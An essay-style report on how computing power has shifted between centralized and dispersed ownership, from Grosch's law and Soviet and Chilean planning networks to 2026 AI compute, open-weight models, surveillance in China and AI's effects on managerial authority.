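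The evidence for Grosch's law was weaker than its influence suggests. In a letter that Computerwoche printed as *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch recalled plotting his "paltry points" on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950, before anyone mass-produced computers. They included points for log tables, desk calculators and punched-card machines. Kenneth Knight later analyzed computers from 1944 to 1967 and got a result close to Grosch's. But according to *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025), Knight assumed the same rate of improvement in every year, and the data for individual years do not fit the law well. Another test cited by d'Oliveira found that the law held for scientific calculations but not for commercial data processing, which was what most firms wanted computers for.

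### How small computers became cheap

In 1965 a mainframe typically cost between $500,000 and $2 million, while the first successful minicomputers cost about $25,000. By 1977, according to d'Oliveira, the cheapest systems cost less than $15,000, down from $150,000 a decade earlier. King found that by 1980 buyers could get a small computer with a disk drive, a terminal and a printer for less than $6,000.

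These machines did not fit Grosch's law. Ein-Dor's *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985) found that the law seemed to hold within groups of similarly sized computers but not between groups, so a large mainframe might be better value than a small one but not than a microcomputer. Mendelson's *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) found no economies of scale. If so, ten machines at $100,000 each provide as much computing power as one at $1 million, and an organization can put them wherever they are most useful.

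A likely reason is that microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip, sold in such large numbers. Suppose a processor costs $50 million to design. The design adds $50,000 to the cost of each mainframe if the maker sells 1,000 of them, but only $5 to the cost of each chip if it sells ten million. Large scale still made computing cheaper, but the savings now came from producing many identical chips, so buyers no longer needed a large machine to benefit. By the early 1990s, microprocessors had displaced almost every other kind of processor.

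Low prices also changed who could approve a purchase. King describes departments that bought minicomputers in parts, each cheap enough for a junior manager to approve. One printer manufacturer was considering whether to spend $300,000 on its central data center when it discovered that other departments had spent more than $1 million on small computers in the previous year without telling the data-processing department.

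Many departments wanted their own machine because the central one served them badly. d'Oliveira collected about forty cases, mostly from trade journals. At First National Citibank, a simple request for information had passed through a dozen people and taken ten days. A chemist at Berkeley calculated that a minicomputer gave him three times as much computing per dollar as the laboratory's large machine, though d'Oliveira considered the figure debatable. The cases show why some organizations decentralized their computing but not how common this was, because d'Oliveira mostly looked for organizations that had done so.

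King doubted that these departments were saving money. He cited an estimate that hardware cost seven times as much as software in 1955, but that software would cost nine times as much as hardware by 1985, so a cheap computer reduced only the smaller cost. One university's finance office stopped using the campus computer center and started its own operation with one minicomputer and a staff of 10. Three years later it had two minicomputers, was buying a third and had a staff of 40. King thought central computing would usually remain cheaper overall, but he did not expect better cost estimates to settle disputes that were really about control.

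### Did computing move in cycles?

*Centralization/decentralization cycles in computing* (Peak and Azadmanesh, 1997) looks for a pattern in 36 years of American computer sales. It treats strong mainframe sales as a sign of centralized computing and strong sales of smaller machines as a sign of decentralized computing.

| Period | Dominant approach | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1978 | Central | Mainframes and economies of scale |
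| 1979–1984 | Dispersed | Cheaper and better minicomputers |
| 1985–1989 | Central | Large databases, and poor standards for linking small machines |
| 1990–1997 | Dispersed | Desktop computers and standard networks |
| From 1997 | Hybrid, mostly central | High cost of supporting desktop computers, and better central servers |

The second central period is doubtful. Mainframe sales rose above their trend in the late 1980s, but that trend, adjusted for inflation, had been flat since about 1976. Throughout the period, microcomputers gained market share and mainframes lost it. Peak and Azadmanesh also had to combine sources that sometimes differed by 40%, and two cycles are too few to show that a third will follow. Their data fit a simpler explanation almost as well, in which small computers spread steadily from the 1970s and large ones had one period of stronger sales.

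Peak and Azadmanesh's forecast was better than their account of cycles. They noticed that firms were moving servers, the computers that store and send data for others, out of departments and into central data centers. Fewer than 1% of the research firm Gartner's large clients had servers in their data centers in 1994, but nearly all did a year later. Peak and Azadmanesh expected a new kind of centralization in which mainframes would play a large part. Computing did later centralize in cloud companies' data centers, but those companies mostly used racks of machines built from microprocessors rather than mainframes.

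These companies get economies of scale from buying in bulk and spreading fixed costs over many machines. They can also reduce the problem of peak demand that worried Greenberger. Suppose ten firms each need 100 servers at their busiest and 20 the rest of the time. They would need 1,000 in total if each owned its own, but if no more than two are ever at their busiest at the same time, they can share 360.

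Greenberger was therefore right about giant private firms, though they arrived later than he expected and did not become a regulated monopoly. He did not foresee that hundreds of millions of people would also own computers. About 200 million microcomputers were in use by the mid-1990s. Most of those people kept buying their own machines after the cloud arrived, but they increasingly used them to connect to computers that someone else owned.

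### Who owns AI computing in late 2026?

AI has greatly increased spending on large data centers. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together, that is up to $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

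The hardware is also concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. They also report that the capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months. If that rate had always held, about 60% of all AI capacity would be less than a year old. An owner who stopped buying would soon have a small share, so today's owners must keep spending enormous sums to hold their position.

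Ownership of good models is much less concentrated than ownership of hardware, because some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared these with the best closed models available to the public. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

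This measure gives the time since a closed model first matched today's best open one, so it cannot show how long open models will take to reach the current closed record of 368. The lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

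Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability. In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The choice of tests can matter even more for older models. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024, 71 days behind the best closed model of its time. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm, considers it the first open model to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier.

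Most people who use AI own neither the model nor the hardware and pay for access. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a user sends to this open model and $10 per million that it generates. That was half the price of Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.1 Sol. Customers therefore don't always need an open model to get a low price, and the stronger reason to want one is that its developer cannot withdraw it.

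| | Who has it | What they can do | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large numbers of AI chips | A few companies | Train leading models and run many copies | Governments can block further purchases |
| The weights of a closed model | Usually the company that trained it | Choose the customers, prices and rules | Hard to take away, though someone could steal a copy |
| The weights of an open model | Anyone who downloads them | Change the model and run as many copies as their hardware allows | Almost nobody, once they have the file |
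| Access to a closed model | Its customers | Use the model on its owner's terms | The owner |

A few companies can keep the power to refuse access to computing even when that access is cheap and nearly universal. The last row describes this situation, as does the invented example of the independent grocers who all rented their ordering software from one supplier.

### Training, copying and running models

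If almost no one can afford the computing needed to train a leading model, only a few companies will own one. Recent evidence suggests this barrier is lower than many people thought. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms, rather than more computing, have contributed most to the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. These included some of the most capable models of their time, and outsiders had typically overestimated the computing they took.

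Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips for 100 days and cost roughly $140 million. Many large firms and most governments could pay that, but it excludes salaries, data, failed attempts and the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company with more chips may also find better algorithms sooner.

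Whether better algorithms help followers depends on how fast the algorithms spread. If an improvement lets everyone train a given model for a third of the price, a follower can soon afford what only the leader could afford before. If the leader keeps the improvement secret, its lead grows. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening, partly because laboratories publish little about how they use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they divide their computing.

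The value of a three-month lead also depends on the task. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open models greatly reduce the cost of tasks they can already do well. A firm that processes invoices loses little by using a three-month-old model, but a firm competing to discover a drug might lose the race. A model can also be dangerous without being the best. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that led its cybersecurity index, could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

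Once someone has trained a model, copying it costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary disk. Running it takes far more expensive equipment. Suppose the hardware for one copy costs $1 an hour, or $8,760 for a year of continuous use. A small business could afford that, but 100,000 copies would cost $876 million a year. Publishing the weights gives small businesses and large companies the same model, but only a large company can afford to run 100,000 copies of it. If the advantage from AI comes mainly from running many copies, open weights will do much less to spread power than the short lag between closed and open models suggests.

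Someone also has to pay to train each new open model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. A company that gives away its model's weights lets competitors sell access to the model, which makes it harder for the company to recover the cost of training.

Governments now influence who can use computing power by controlling chips. On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese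 AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent any chips abroad.

Such controls could concentrate AI in fewer companies within the United States, as well as in fewer countries. If Chinese companies stopped publishing strong models, the best open-weight model would be the American one that was 177 days behind in early December, so the lag would roughly double. American firms that now rely on Chinese models would have more reason to rent from the few companies that own the best closed models.

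Controls on computing are practical only while computing requires a lot of scarce, expensive hardware. King doubted that managers could stop their departments from buying $6,000 computers, since staff could disobey a ban or dispute what counted as a computer. If better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a given model, governments will find it harder to control who can train it, though they may still be able to control who can run a hundred thousand copies.

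## Did computers enable central planning or strengthen autocrats?

In the 20th century, socialist governments tried to make most economic decisions themselves, and some of their planners hoped that computers would help. Economists had been arguing since 1920 about whether such planning could work. That year Ludwig von Mises claimed that nobody could put a sensible price on a factory unless private owners could buy and sell it. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. The board would raise the price of steel if factories wanted more than the mills produced, and lower it if steel piled up.

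### What a planner would have to know

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that this kind of reasoning left out the hardest part, because no single person ever knows every resource, every technique and everyone's wants. Millions of people each hold a little of this information, and what they know is often incomplete or contradictory. If a planner already had all of it, the rest would be a problem of logic.

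Much of the knowledge a planner needs is what Hayek called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, which ship is leaving half empty, and who has spare stock when a delivery fails. A central office would struggle to use such knowledge even if everyone reported it honestly. It would have to turn the reports into statistics, which treat things as alike even when their differences matter. If its table shows 1,000 trucks but 300 are on the wrong side of the country, a plan that needs all 1,000 will fail. Circumstances also change daily, so a report may be out of date before the order comes back. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot had to make such decisions.

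That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices provided that information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know about the mine.

Most of Hayek's examples are facts that someone could write down, given enough time. Later readers often add tacit knowledge, which people cannot easily put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig include both kinds of knowledge and think AI weakens Hayek's argument by making local knowledge easier to record and move.

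### A computer in place of the market

In an essay published in 1967, Lange wrote that computers had made his own trial-and-error method unnecessary. Hayek and others had argued that a planner could not solve the thousands of equations that describe an economy, but Lange now expected a computer to solve them in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, and called it slow because it works through booms, slumps and sudden losses for people who did nothing wrong.

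He wanted to keep some markets, since some problems would be too big for any computer and socialist countries already sold consumer goods in shops. But he thought markets were a poor guide to long-term investment, because today's prices reflect today's conditions and a big investment changes those conditions. People did not want television sets, for example, until there was a television industry. For these investments, planners could choose a goal, such as the largest rise in national income, and have a computer work out what each resource would be worth in reaching it.

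Lange was too optimistic about the machines of his day. Suppose an economy has a million products and each adds one linear equation. Solving the equations by the standard method takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A computer that performs a million operations a second would need about 21,000 years. A single modern AI chip, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could in principle finish in about half an hour.

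Faster computers therefore overcome the objection about equations but do little about Hayek's. A program can only work with the numbers that people or instruments give it. If a factory could make 120 tractors a month but its director reports that it can make only 100, the program will find the best plan based on the wrong number.

### The Soviet network

Soviet scientists began proposing computerized planning in the 1950s. In 1959 an army engineer, Anatoly Kitov, suggested that civilian planners share the military's computers. According to Mamali's (2017) review of Benjamin Peters's history of the Soviet networks, Kitov faced a show trial and lost his party membership and his post.

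Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kyiv, proposed a much larger scheme in 1962. His network, later called OGAS, would have connected a computer center in Moscow to about 200 centers in other cities and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. It would also have kept a file on every worker and handled payments electronically, so that people could eventually do without cash. Glushkov estimated that it would cost at least 100 billion rubles, about four times what the Soviet Union was later expected to spend on all computing in its economy between 1966 and 1985.

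The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, considered the plan on October 1, 1970. According to The Calvert Journal, the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, had promised their support but were away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it. He described a poultry farm that had increased egg production by using a computer to switch the lights on and off and play music when hens laid eggs. He proposed allowing computers at important production sites but not the network that would have linked them. The review of *How Not to Network a Nation* on Danny Reviews quotes Peters's judgement that the committee "neither fully rejected nor approved" OGAS. A party congress endorsed a version of the idea the next year, but nobody built the national network.

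Peters blames rivalry between institutions for OGAS's failure. In the introduction to his book, reproduced in e-flux Conversations' *How Not to Network a Nation*, he contrasts OGAS with ARPANET, the American network that preceded the internet. The American government funded ARPANET and the researchers cooperated, while Soviet ministries competed without rules to restrain them, so "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, he told Hutchings that the Soviet state was a hierarchy in principle but a "heterarchy" in practice, with several competing chains of authority.

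Research in Russian archives has since complicated this account. Safronov (2019), in *The Gosplan Automated Planning System as a Necessary Step*, shows that Gosplan, the state planning committee, did build and launch a computer system, and then argued that other agencies should connect their systems to it, with Gosplan's at the center. *Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations of Computerization of Planning in the USSR* (2022) disputes the common view that officials opposed computerized planning as such. It finds that each agency wanted to lead the effort, that the computers and software were poor, and that nobody knew how to turn much of the planners' work into algorithms. It concludes that the main obstacle was "the lack of command in the command economy", which is close to Peters's view.

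### Why factory directors hid the truth

OGAS never ran, so it provides no evidence of whether a computer could do what a market does. The smaller systems that Soviet factories installed are more informative. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987) found that after two decades only 8.4% of about 44,000 industrial enterprises had a computerized management system, although about a third of enterprises with more than 500 workers had one. Most of these systems only made accounting faster.

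Bad equipment was one reason, since the most common mainframes broke down about once a week. But according to the report, the directors' incentives mattered more. Supplies were always short, so directors asked for more than they needed. Ministries expected this and cut their requests. Suppose a ministry cuts every request by a sixth. A director who needs 100 tons of steel asks for 120 and gets 100. If a computer sends in the true figure, the factory gets about 83 tons. Similarly, a radio factory in Barnaul had its requests cut by its ministry repeatedly, even when accurate computer reports supported them.

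Even truthful data were of little use when the rest of the system could not act on them. A television factory in Lviv could calculate to the minute when it needed parts, but planners scheduled its deliveries only to within three or four months, so it kept losing about as much working time as before.

These cases support Hayek's conclusion for a reason he did not stress. He was mainly concerned with knowledge that is hard to send to a planner, while Soviet directors often had figures that were easy to send and good reasons to falsify them. Automatic instruments can sometimes bypass the people who would falsify the figures, as China's pollution monitors did. But someone must have the power to install the instruments against the wishes of those they expose, and in the Soviet Union neither Glushkov nor Gosplan had that power over the ministries.

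### Cybersyn

Chile tried a cheaper and less centralized approach. Salvador Allende, a socialist elected president in 1970, brought the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries under state control by the end of 1971. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes how Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old official, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run them. Beer specialized in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organizations.

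Beer could use only one mainframe, but the state telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines. He planned for factories to use them to send a few production figures every day. A program would compare each figure with its normal range and work out whether an unusual one was a fluke or the start of a trend. Officials could then concentrate on the factories in trouble instead of reading long monthly reports on every factory. An economic simulator and a control room would help them decide what to do.

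In this design, Beer took Hayek's problem more seriously than Glushkov did in his. Beer wanted workers to build the models of their own factories, because he thought nobody knew a plant better than someone who had spent a lifetime in it. He said he was trying to hand power down. But ministers could have used the same daily figures to interfere more, and Beer had no way to stop them.

The network's main test came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to halt the economy. Officials used the telex machines to find out which roads were open and where fuel and raw materials were running short. Beer estimated that they sent 2,000 messages a day. Medina thinks this helped the government survive, though Allende also brought military officers into his cabinet before the strike ended. The network was useful because it let people quickly tell one another what was happening, and the forecasting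 program had little to do with that.

Flores concluded that the system could do nothing about Chile's larger problems, including inflation, falling copper prices and a lack of foreign credit. The United States was also deliberately damaging the economy. In September 1973 the army overthrew Allende, and the project ended with his government. According to MIT's STS program, Cybersyn was never fully implemented. Its two years under these conditions provide very little evidence about whether it could have run an economy in peacetime.

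### Would the internet bring down dictators?

By the 1990s many people in the West expected computers to weaken authoritarian governments. In 1996 the activist John Perry Barlow declared that governments had no sovereignty over cyberspace. In 2000 President Bill Clinton compared China's efforts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to the wall. People who held this view thought that censors could watch a few newspapers but not millions of people, and that protesters could now find one another easily. They also thought that a government that kept the internet out would fall behind economically.

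Critics soon answered that governments could shape the internet too. Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code* (1999) that the internet's freedom came from its design, which governments and companies could change. In *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (2003), Shanthi Kalathil and Taylor Boas examined eight authoritarian countries and found that most of their governments were steering the internet's growth to serve their goals. Evgeny Morozov added in *The Net Delusion* (2011) that police could use social networks to learn who knew whom.

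The evidence supports the optimists' view that the internet can turn people against their government, but only where people can read freely. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) used surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 and found that approval of the government fell as fast mobile internet reached a region, but only in countries that did not censor the internet. In a field experiment, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass China's censorship. Free access alone did not lead the students to look for politically sensitive news. Students who were also temporarily encouraged to read it kept reading it after the encouragement ended, and became more critical of the government. A censor may therefore only need to make forbidden news slightly inconvenient to reach, as long as few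 people look for it.

Evidence on protest is also fairly favorable to the optimists. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied how the social network VK affected the 2011 protests in Russia. VK's first users were mostly its founder's fellow students in St Petersburg, so it spread sooner to their home cities, for reasons unrelated to politics. A 10% increase in VK users made a protest 4.6% more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19%. But VK also increased support for the government, so it seems to have helped existing opponents organize without creating new ones. In Africa, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) found that mobile phones increased protest during economic downturns.

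The forecast was least accurate about whether regimes would change. Rød and Weidmann (2015) compared authoritarian countries over nearly two decades and found no sign that the internet moved them towards democracy. Governments that most wanted to prevent independent public debate were more likely to expand access. Their later book found that internet access made protests less common in autocracies overall, but helped protests continue and spread once they had started. This may be because governments can use the internet to discourage protests in advance but find it harder to stop people from using it once they are in the streets.

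Internet access can also change the kind of violence a government uses. Gohdes (2020) classified killings by the Syrian government during the civil war as targeted at specific people or indiscriminate, and found that a larger share were targeted where internet access was better. This fits Morozov's warning, because a government that cuts off the internet also loses information about its opponents.

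### Facial recognition in China

It is harder for protesters to hide their faces than to avoid posting online. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman tested whether Chinese officials buy facial-recognition systems in response to unrest, and whether the systems work. They combined news reports of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition, and more high-resolution cameras for it, in the quarter after an incident.

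It is harder to tell whether these purchases reduced protest, because governments buy more where they expect trouble. The study therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not how many cameras a city already has. If fine weather raises the number of protests from 10 to 14 in a city with few facial-recognition systems, but only from 10 to 11 in a similar city with many, the systems have probably discouraged some people from protesting. The study found that weather favorable to unrest did have less effect in places that had bought more of the technology.

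The result is only suggestive, because a city that buys cameras may hire more police at the same time, and the study cannot fully separate their effects. It also relies on news reports, so a city that became better at suppressing news of protests would appear to have fewer protests than it did.

The same contracts helped the companies that won them. These companies produced about 49% more software in the two years after a contract than before, including products for private customers, and became more likely to export. If this is typical, repression and innovation can support each other, at least in a technology the police want to buy.

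### Can a regime outlast its economy?

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, an essay in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) argues that central control eventually stifles innovation. He holds that central bureaucracies are good at catching up because they can copy a known technology and judge each factory by what others have already achieved. Nobody has such a benchmark for a new technology, so progress depends on many people trying different things. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a ministry that backs one project will probably fail, but there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent firms will succeed.

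Frey's main example is the computer industry. The Soviet government built a rival to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow, and ran it from the capital, while inventors in Silicon Valley moved between firms that were trying different ideas. By 1980, Japan's closely coordinated companies had made its car workers 17% more productive than American ones, mostly by improving existing products. But Japanese companies lost ground when software became more important than hardware. Frey thinks China is now making a similar mistake by favoring politically reliable companies, and that the United States is making another by letting a few large companies dominate.

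These are a few large cases with many possible causes, and China fits the argument only partly. Tighter party control has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing the world's best open-weight models, and the facial-recognition companies became more innovative by working for the state. Frey could reply that the most innovative Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, have lacked strong political connections, and that he expects a centralized country to be good at catching up.

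Even if Frey is right about growth, autocrats won't necessarily give up control or lose power. Suppose an open economy would give a ruler 50% more revenue each year but raise the yearly risk of overthrow from 2% to 5%. The ruler would last 20 years on average instead of 50 and collect only 60% as much in total, so a selfish ruler would keep the economy closed. The Soviet economy had been slowing for about two decades before the state collapsed in 1991, and the governments of Cuba and North Korea have survived much worse.

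Weak growth becomes dangerous to a ruler who can no longer fund the army and police, or whose foreign rivals get too far ahead. Copying foreign technology can postpone both problems. Frey himself says that an autocracy can adopt what freer countries have invented, including surveillance technology.

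## What has AI done so far to authority inside organizations?

Hayek thought the person on the spot had to make decisions because a central office could never know enough. Many firms have since bought software that gives head office that person's knowledge or does part of that person's job. The largest studies of the effects cover earlier kinds of AI, such as forecasting programs and industrial robots. There is less evidence on chatbots and agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and few studies of them measure who makes the decisions.

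### Forecasts for headquarters

Labro, Lang and Omartian (2023), in *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority*, used confidential census data on more than 25,000 American factories. Predictive analytics uses AI or ordinary statistics to forecast things like demand, defects and staffing needs from past data. Where plants used more of it, headquarters left fewer decisions to local managers and took more control of hiring, promotion, pay, advertising, prices, new products, capital spending and which data the plants collected. These plants also spent less on managers' pay.

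Bloom and colleagues had asked about many of the same decisions and found that plant managers had more authority at firms with ERP. Both results can be right, because ERP gives plant managers facts they lacked, while a good sales forecast gives headquarters information that only the plant manager used to have. In the Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, Labro calls the data a substitute for the plant manager's "private informational advantage". But headquarters could have sent the forecasts to the plants and let the managers act on them. Labro found it most interesting that headquarters chose to centralize instead. Leavitt and Whisler had guessed in 1958 that executives would make that choice.

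The results for pay are harder to explain. By Prendergast's reasoning, a firm that can measure results better should delegate more and reward people for success. The plants got more accurate targets, and their firms tied bonuses, promotions and dismissals more closely to measured performance but delegated less. The researchers had expected performance pay to weaken as authority moved up. Perhaps a precise enough target works like an order. If headquarters can forecast that a plant should make 9,800 units a week with 52 workers, a manager who must hit that number has little left to decide. The manager may also lose a bonus because of prices that someone else set.

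Firms may have bought the software because they already wanted to centralize. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, an earlier version of the study, addressed this by using increases in the government's demand for data, and the results held. A plant that has to collect figures for a regulator can also use them for forecasts, whether or not headquarters trusts its manager. However, the software was most common in stable industries, and plant managers may keep more authority in the changing markets where Zannetos and Sertel expected firms to continue delegating.

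Lehmann's *HR analytics* (2026) found the opposite for a similar technology. Swiss organizations that used data analysis to manage their staff were more decentralized, in both operational and strategic decisions, than those that did not. Lehmann suggests that such software can also give local managers new information, and that it makes delegation safer by revealing what subordinates do. The statistical method adjusts for how likely each organization was to use the software and for how authority varies with its other characteristics, and it still works if only one of those adjustments is right. But it can't adjust for unrecorded factors, such as a founder who both trusts the staff and likes new software.

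### Robots and managers in Canada

In Canada, robots were linked to decisions moving both up and down, and managers lost them either way. Dixon, Hong and Wu (2021), in *The Robot Revolution*, could identify which firms had robots because Canada makes hardly any, so customs records show who imported them. They matched these records to a government survey of workplaces that asked who normally made certain decisions. The Statistics Canada version of the study, Dixon (2020), in *The Employment Consequences of Robots*, gives the results for two of them, from 2003 and 2005:

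| Workplaces with more robots: who decides? | Ordinary workers | Managers and supervisors | Owners or headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | More often | Less often | No clear change |
| Choice of production technology | No clear change | Less often | More often |

By these estimates, doubling a workplace's stock of robots was associated with a shift of about five percentage points in each of the four cases that showed a clear change. For example, if workers decided about training in 10 of 100 such workplaces before the doubling, they would decide in about 15 afterwards.

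Workplaces with more robots had fewer managers, and each supervisor oversaw more people. Dixon and colleagues think this is because managers spend much of their time checking for mistakes and slacking, and robots make fewer mistakes and don't slack off. Before workplaces adopted robots, their number of managers followed the same trend as at other workplaces, and it began to fall in the first year after adoption. Adopters were also no more interested than others in cutting labor costs. Both facts make it less likely that firms bought robots as part of an existing plan to cut managers.

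The shift of training decisions to workers may not mean that any individual worker gained freedom. Firms with more robots employed fewer workers with mid-level skills and more with low or high skills. If an engineer who chooses her own courses replaces a machinist whose supervisor chose them, the survey shows decentralization even though the machinist never gained that choice. The robots also welded, painted and packed, and had little in common with a chatbot.

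### Do firms that invest in AI become flatter?

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) studied AI more directly in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*. They measured a firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees with skills such as machine learning, using online résumés covering about 64% of full-time American workers. They followed public companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018.

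An increase of one standard deviation in the share of AI workers went with a 1.6% rise in the share of junior employees, a 0.8% fall for middle managers and a 0.7% fall for senior managers. These figures are presumably percentage points of the whole workforce, since they almost cancel out. A company with 10,000 employees would then have about 160 more junior employees, 80 fewer middle managers and 70 fewer senior managers than it otherwise would. How top-heavy a company was at the start did not predict how much it later invested in AI, so the pattern isn't just a result of flatter companies investing more.

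These figures are shares of the workforce, and companies that invested in AI also grew faster. A company that goes from 300 managers among 1,000 employees to 310 among 1,100 has become flatter, even though it added 10 managers.

The résumés also show job levels, not who makes decisions. Ivanchev (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and firm-level labor and organizational dynamics*, a summary for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, attributes the flattening partly to greater autonomy for employees. Greater autonomy follows from Garicano's model, in which workers who know more need fewer managers, but Babina and colleagues did not measure it. Wulf found that flatter firms in the 1990s often gave more control to the top. The label "junior" is also misleading because it includes people who work alone and manage nobody, such as an experienced data scientist who may have a good deal of influence.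 Many of the new AI specialists probably fall into this group, so hiring them could flatten a company on paper without changing anyone else's job.

### Who decides when software recommends?

Surveys of authority usually ask who makes a decision. That question worked well enough when computers mainly stored and sent information, but it is harder to answer when software proposes the decision and a person may reject it.

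In the 1980s, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the headquarters of the Mrs. Fields chain of cookie shops used a program to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, when to call in extra staff and even when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the chain's co-founder, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart likewise had managers at headquarters choose the items each store would stock.

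FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a less clear case, a car-parts retailer that sells nearly half a million different parts but has room for only about 25,000 in an average shop. A model recommends which parts to stock in each of thousands of shops, and a handful of managers can override it. If there were five managers and 5,000 shops, each manager would be responsible for 25 million stocking choices. Nobody could look at most of these, so the model's recommendation must stand nearly every time, even though a survey would correctly record that people have the final say.

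Researchers could deal with this by recording how often people depart from the software's advice and what happens to them when they do. A manager who must explain each override of a forecast to head office has less freedom than one who can override it without explanation. None of the large studies of plants, robots or résumés recorded this.

### Predictions about generative AI

Generative AI produces text, code and images, so it can help with problems that workers used to take to an expert. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds generative AI to a model much like Garicano's, with experts in place of managers. In this model, the AI makes mistakes, and the firm can use it to replace or assist either workers or experts.

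If AI automates part of the workers' job, the firm hires fewer but more knowledgeable workers, who check the AI's output and keep costly problems from reaching the experts. If AI assists the workers instead, the firm can hire people who know less. The same software could therefore be used by workers with more judgement of their own or with less, depending on whether it automates part of their job or assists them.

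The model also predicts that spans of control will first shrink and then widen as AI improves. For example, a firm's workers might each handle 100 cases a week and pass 10 of them to an expert, who can answer 200 questions a week and so serve 20 workers. If AI then lets each worker handle 200 cases, but workers still pass up a tenth of them, each worker asks 20 questions a week and an expert can serve only 10 workers. If better AI later cuts the share passed up to 2%, each worker asks four questions a week and an expert can serve 50 workers. Whether a researcher found that AI had narrowed or widened spans at this firm would depend on when they visited.

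Recent employment data do little to test such predictions. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked payment records to workforce data for 21,559 American firms. Those that spent most heavily on generative AI grew their employment by about 10% after adopting it, and their entry-level employment by 12%. If 40% of a firm's staff were entry-level before adoption, about 41% would be afterwards. The firm would be slightly flatter, but these figures don't show whether any given decision moved up the hierarchy, moved down or stayed where it was.

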